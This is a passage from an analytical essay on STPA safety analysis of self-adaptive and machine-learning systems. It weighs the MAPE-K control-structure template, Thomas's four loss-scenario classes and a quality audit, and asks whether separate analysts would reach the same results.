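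7. If relevant, add whatever sits above the managing system and can change its goals.

The analyst then classifies each adaptation by its effect on safety. The class determines a list of "analysis obligations", possibilities the analyst has to consider when looking for UCAs and loss scenarios.

| Type | What the managing system does | Possibilities to consider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Changes nothing that affects safety | A Probe or Effector interferes with the managed system, for example by using up a controller's processor time |
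| I | Picks from options that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions | It uses an option outside the set; the stored set is corrupt; an Effector applies an option wrongly; a Probe interferes |
| II | Picks from options that are safe only in certain conditions | It applies an option in the wrong conditions; the Monitor updates the Knowledge wrongly, late or not at all; a Probe gives bad data; a stored model is wrong |
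| III | Uses options that nobody could show to be safe in advance | As for type II; also, the fail-safe action comes late or not at all, or the goals are out of date or in conflict |

These possibilities become the parts of a loss scenario. In one example, a network of wireless sensors reports incidents to security staff. Interference stops some sensors from transmitting, so the network should change its configuration. But the Knowledge contains conflicting goals, so the Planner cannot find a configuration that meets them all and sends no plan. An incident then happens, and the staff are not told about it.

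### Three systems and two analysts

Diemert and Weber tried the method on the water heater, the sensor network and an unmanned underwater vehicle:

| System | Type | Hazards | UCAs | Loss scenarios | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | II | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Sensor network | III | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| Underwater vehicle | III | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

They report that the template gave diagrams a useful amount of detail and had a place for every component. This was likely from the start, because they had invented the water heater and chose the other two systems partly because those systems used MAPE-K. The scenario counts also reflect the analysts' decision to write only one or two scenarios for each UCA, since a UCA can have a huge number.

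They write that "control structure modelling is subject to variability arising from the perspectives of analysts", and that this matters a lot because the rest of STPA builds on the diagram. They think their method helps for two reasons. First, the seven steps organised their thinking, and they often went back to the published descriptions to check a detail while following them. This surprised them, because they had written the steps only to argue that the template was valid. Second, the obligations guarantee a minimum set of UCAs and causes.

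Both reasons are plausible. Two analysts who consult the same document to identify what does the Monitor's job are at least using the same evidence. But Diemert and Weber did not have several people analyse one system separately, and they concede that different analysts might still produce widely different results. Their conclusion that a preliminary evaluation suggests the method is repeatable therefore rests on their own impressions as its designers.

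They do suggest a trial to test effectiveness, with one group using ordinary STPA and another using the template. They would compare the number of UCAs and scenarios, the complexity of the diagrams and the effort. These measures would not show whether the people using the template agreed with each other, which would require comparing the content of the analyses within each group.

### Which box a trained model goes in

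None of the three system descriptions includes a trained model, so this example is invented. Suppose the car that brakes for pedestrians gets a second network, which judges from the camera picture whether the road is dark. If the second network judges that it is, the car lowers the detector's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3, and a pedestrian who scores 0.35 goes on the list. One night the second network judges a dark road with a few street lamps to be light. The cut-off stays at 0.5, so the pedestrian stays off the list and the car hits her.

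An analyst could defend at least four places in the template for this network:

| Place | Reason | Where the mistake appears, if the adaptation is type II |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | It reports a measurement, "dark" or "light" | Cause in a loss scenario: the Probe gives incorrect data |
| Monitor | It turns a raw picture into an entry in the Knowledge | UCA: the Monitor updates the Knowledge incorrectly |
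| Analyzer | Its output settles which cut-off suits the road | UCA: the Analyzer selects an option in the wrong conditions |
| Knowledge | Its weights amount to a model of what a dark road looks like | Cause in a loss scenario: a stored model is wrong |

The choice between Probe and Monitor is much the same as the choice between drawings A and B of the pedestrian detector. The template does specify that a Monitor is a controller. That is doubtful by the signs in the *STPA Handbook*, since a Monitor can set off an analysis but mostly supplies information. Analysts who adopt the template will still agree on it as a convention, but they will have to decide whether the network is the Monitor.

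If engineers built the car around MAPE-K, their documents probably name the Monitor and the analyst can look it up. Identifying the Monitor is harder if a single network goes straight from the picture to a new cut-off, because that network does the work of all four controllers. Diemert and Weber warn that their method may not apply to other designs. The template also doesn't help with the original pedestrian detector, which belongs to the managed system, where sensors are optional.

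The results also depend on how the analyst classifies the adaptation. An analyst who thinks both cut-offs are safe on any road will call it type I, and the list for type I doesn't include a Monitor that gets the conditions wrong. An analyst who thinks 0.5 is safe only in good light will call it type II, where that mistake is among the main ones to consider. The first analyst may still find that mistake, since a Monitor drawn as a controller gets its own row in step 3. Diemert and Weber also expect analysts to revise the type if a UCA or scenario gives them a reason to.

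### Fixed wording for loss scenarios

Thomas's strict format for UCAs covered step 3, but step 4, the search for causes, remained loosely defined for longer. In *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving*, Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues (2016) describe their search as a brainstorming session that ended when nobody could think of more causes. Although they had lists of common causes, they found that completeness still depended on the participants' expertise and imagination.

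Thomas proposes four classes of scenario to fix this. He lists "improved consistency and repeatability" and less dependence on the analyst among their advantages. Part of this follows from the method itself. The underwater vehicle's 45 UCAs would give 180 pairs of opening statements, and two analysts who started with the same 45 UCAs would write nearly the same pairs. They would also know when to stop, whereas Diemert and Weber had to choose their 60 scenarios by judgment.

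Agreement is less certain after that, when the analysts look for causes. Thomas's quick method is to ask people who know the system. He says the analyst may not be an expert in it and needs the classes mainly to ask good questions. The result may then depend less on the analyst and more on which engineer the analyst asks. For more rigour, he has the analyst go through a general model of a controller part by part. This should narrow the differences, but the controller model includes a process model, which is hard to fill in for a neural network.

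The classes also don't prevent differences that arise earlier. Two analysts who draw Apollo at different levels of detail can follow the wording exactly and still put the same missed pedestrian in different classes. Analysts must also choose how to group detailed scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues present the four classes as guiding questions for step 4, and they still had to make that choice.

As evidence, Thomas lists fourteen applications from 2016 to 2024 in nuclear power, spacecraft, aviation, cars, communications and software, and reports that each one found critical scenarios that people had overlooked. Elsewhere in the slides, he mentions catastrophic flaws in certified aircraft control systems, found just before the systems went into operation, and flaws in online software, found about a week before they would have caused large outages.

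This is decent evidence that the classes help people find things, although a second look with another method might have found some of them too. It is hardly evidence about agreement, because Thomas gives no case in which two analysts worked separately on one system and no figure for how closely any results matched. He makes the claim in the same words, with the same kind of support, in the other version of the slides. Eleven of the fourteen entries name Thomas or MIT, so the skill of the people involved may explain much of the success.

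Researchers could test this with fairly little work by giving several analysts the same UCAs, teaching only half of them the four classes, and comparing the causes they find. The researchers should leave the opening statements out of the comparison, because those would match by design.

Thomas concedes that the classes add rules and take longer to teach, so any gain in consistency probably depends on training. Engineers are still learning them, for example from STAMP Workshop (2026) slides that apply the four classes to an online service and the people who keep it running.

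### Training, facilitators and sign-off

Rules help only if teams follow them. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government-funded project in which a talented team had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system, with disappointing results. The auditors read the team's diagrams, UCAs and scenarios, interviewed people, and scored the work against the SAE standard on a scale from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed). Of 70 items, 57 scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2, none scored 3, and two did not apply.

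Thomas and Young found three main reasons. The project had no experienced facilitator to look after scope, pace and quality, the team had no formal training in STPA, and nobody had written a plan for reviews and participation. They contrast this with a more successful pattern:

- two to five days of teaching
- a first project with a facilitator, set deliverables and periodic reviews
- presentations that pick out the most important findings, since long spreadsheets are not enough

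They say that the US Air Force did all this in one or two weeks before the flight test of an aircraft flown by AI. For high-stakes projects, they would also require certified analysts, a written plan and formal sign-off by the lead STPA engineer.

The advice is sensible, but the audit covers one project. The low score is also partly unfair, as Thomas and Young acknowledge, because SAE published the standard only in March 2025, after the team had started. They say that without the standard people might have concluded that "STPA doesn't work". The method is hard to blame, since the audit shows the team had barely used it, but the audit gives no direct evidence that the same team would have succeeded with training. The results vanHoudt and Thomas report for regulators are better evidence for training, though the FAA project had no untrained group for comparison.

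Nobody measured agreement in these projects. A facilitator probably increases it, because someone who looks after scope will tend to settle the boundary and the level of detail, the choices that most affect a learned component's role. But if one facilitator helps two teams, their agreement partly reflects that person's habits.

The standard leaves the same choices open. According to the MIT STAMP Workshop presentation, it specifies objectives, general activities and required deliverables for each part of each step, while a companion document, J3187, recommends how to do the work. The presentation gives the four scenario classes as an example of a development that analysts should keep up with. Judging by this outline, one team could draw a network as a sensor and another could draw the same network as a controller, and both would comply if they documented their work properly.

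### Redrawing as a source of findings

Sometimes a drawing keeps changing because the design has a gap in it, though all of these rules treat differences between drawings as a problem. Oscarsson and colleagues analysed a module that lets a research car and a truck coordinate with other vehicles by radio, for a 2016 competition. Two lead analysts did most of the work and held workshops of four to six people with the team building the car. The analysis gave seven hazards, nine control loops and 98 UCAs.

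The architecture changed several times while the analysts were drawing the control structure. They found flaws as they checked each part of the diagram, and the developers, who worked in short cycles, corrected many of them immediately. Some parts had not been defined when the analysis began, including the responsibilities of the supervisory controller, which decides which driving functions to activate.

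If two people had drawn this module separately at that point, one might have made the supervisory controller responsible for choosing which vehicle to follow, and the other might have given that job to the cruise control. Neither would have been wrong, because the designers had not decided. The difference between the drawings would have been a useful finding, and a template that assigned the job automatically might have hidden it. Oscarsson and colleagues later list the supervisory controller not choosing a vehicle as a UCA. The Have Leash researchers' diagram similarly led them to add signals.

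Oscarsson and colleagues believe the process quickly improved the design, but they do not list the flaws. They also describe revisions by a group rather than disagreement between separate analysts. Their evidence applies mainly to unfinished designs. If two analysts draw a finished car differently, the cause is more likely to be their choice of boundary or level of detail.

In discussion, analysts may also overlook a component whose role nobody questions. The module has a perception function that estimates the positions of other vehicles and stores them in a "world model". Perception is not the controller in any of the nine loops, and its faults appear only as causes, for example when perception and radio fail together. In Diemert and Weber's template, perception would probably be the Monitor and the world model the Knowledge, so perception would have its own UCAs. Using the template might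 have led the analysts to ask questions that did not come up in the workshops.

### Agreeing on the same omission

A template can also make analysts miss the same things, which would look like success in a study of agreement. The self-adaptive template lets analysts add the people who train a model only in its optional seventh step, so two analysts who skip that step will both leave those people out. They may also concentrate their UCAs on the adaptation, as Diemert and Weber did, and give less attention to the system underneath.

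Other aids carry the same risk. *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* (Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues, 2023) provides a list of losses and hazards for autonomous mobile systems. The list should save time and reduce differences in wording, but people who start from it may not look for hazards it omits. Tetteh and colleagues have their models recommend repeated runs or a vote among several models where reproducibility matters. A majority vote would discard a real danger if only one model noticed it.

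*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* recommends the control structure as a shared picture that gives people unfamiliar with a system the same understanding of it as everyone else, including when they have to decide quickly during an incident. If the diagram in this paper or any other analysis lacks a control link, everyone who relies on that diagram will be unaware of the link at the same time.

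However, analysts often leave out the same things even without a template. Nearly all the studies in the survey by Qi and colleagues left out the developers, although they had no common diagram to copy. A template can correct such a shared omission. If the seventh step were compulsory for any system with a trained part, everyone using the template would have to consider the developers. Omissions peculiar to one analyst, by contrast, have to be found case by case.

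The order of work probably matters more than whether to use a template. Working separately, two analysts could each draw the system from its documents, then compare their drawings, and only then go through the template for anything both had missed. Where the drawings differed, they would ask the designers, who might know the answer or find that nobody had decided. This takes an extra drawing, and no one has tested whether analysts find more this way than by starting from the template.
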